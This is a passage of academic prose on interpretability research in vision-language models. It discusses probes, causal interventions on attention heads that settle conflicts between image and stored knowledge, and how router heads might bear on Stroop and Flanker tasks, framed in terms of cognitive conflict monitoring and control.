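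This resembles Botvinick and colleagues' distinction between monitoring conflict and adjusting control. But a probe can find information that the model never uses. To show that the signal works as a monitor, researchers would have to change it and check whether the model then resolves the conflict differently.

In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues used images and questions that contradict common knowledge, and found a small set of attention heads that affected whether the model followed the image or its stored knowledge. They could steer the answer by changing these heads, which shows that the heads play a causal role. But the researchers made these changes themselves, and the heads would count as part of a control mechanism only if the instruction changed them in a similar way.

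The router heads from Pavlick's laboratory come closer, because they strengthened whichever source the question asked about, but they may not help with Stroop images. A caption and a picture occupy different positions in the model's input, so a head can select one by attending to its position. The word and its ink colour share the same image tokens, so a head would have to separate the two within a token. Flanker arrows usually occupy different tokens if they are far enough apart. Blocking the router heads might therefore impair Flanker performance but leave Stroop performance largely intact.
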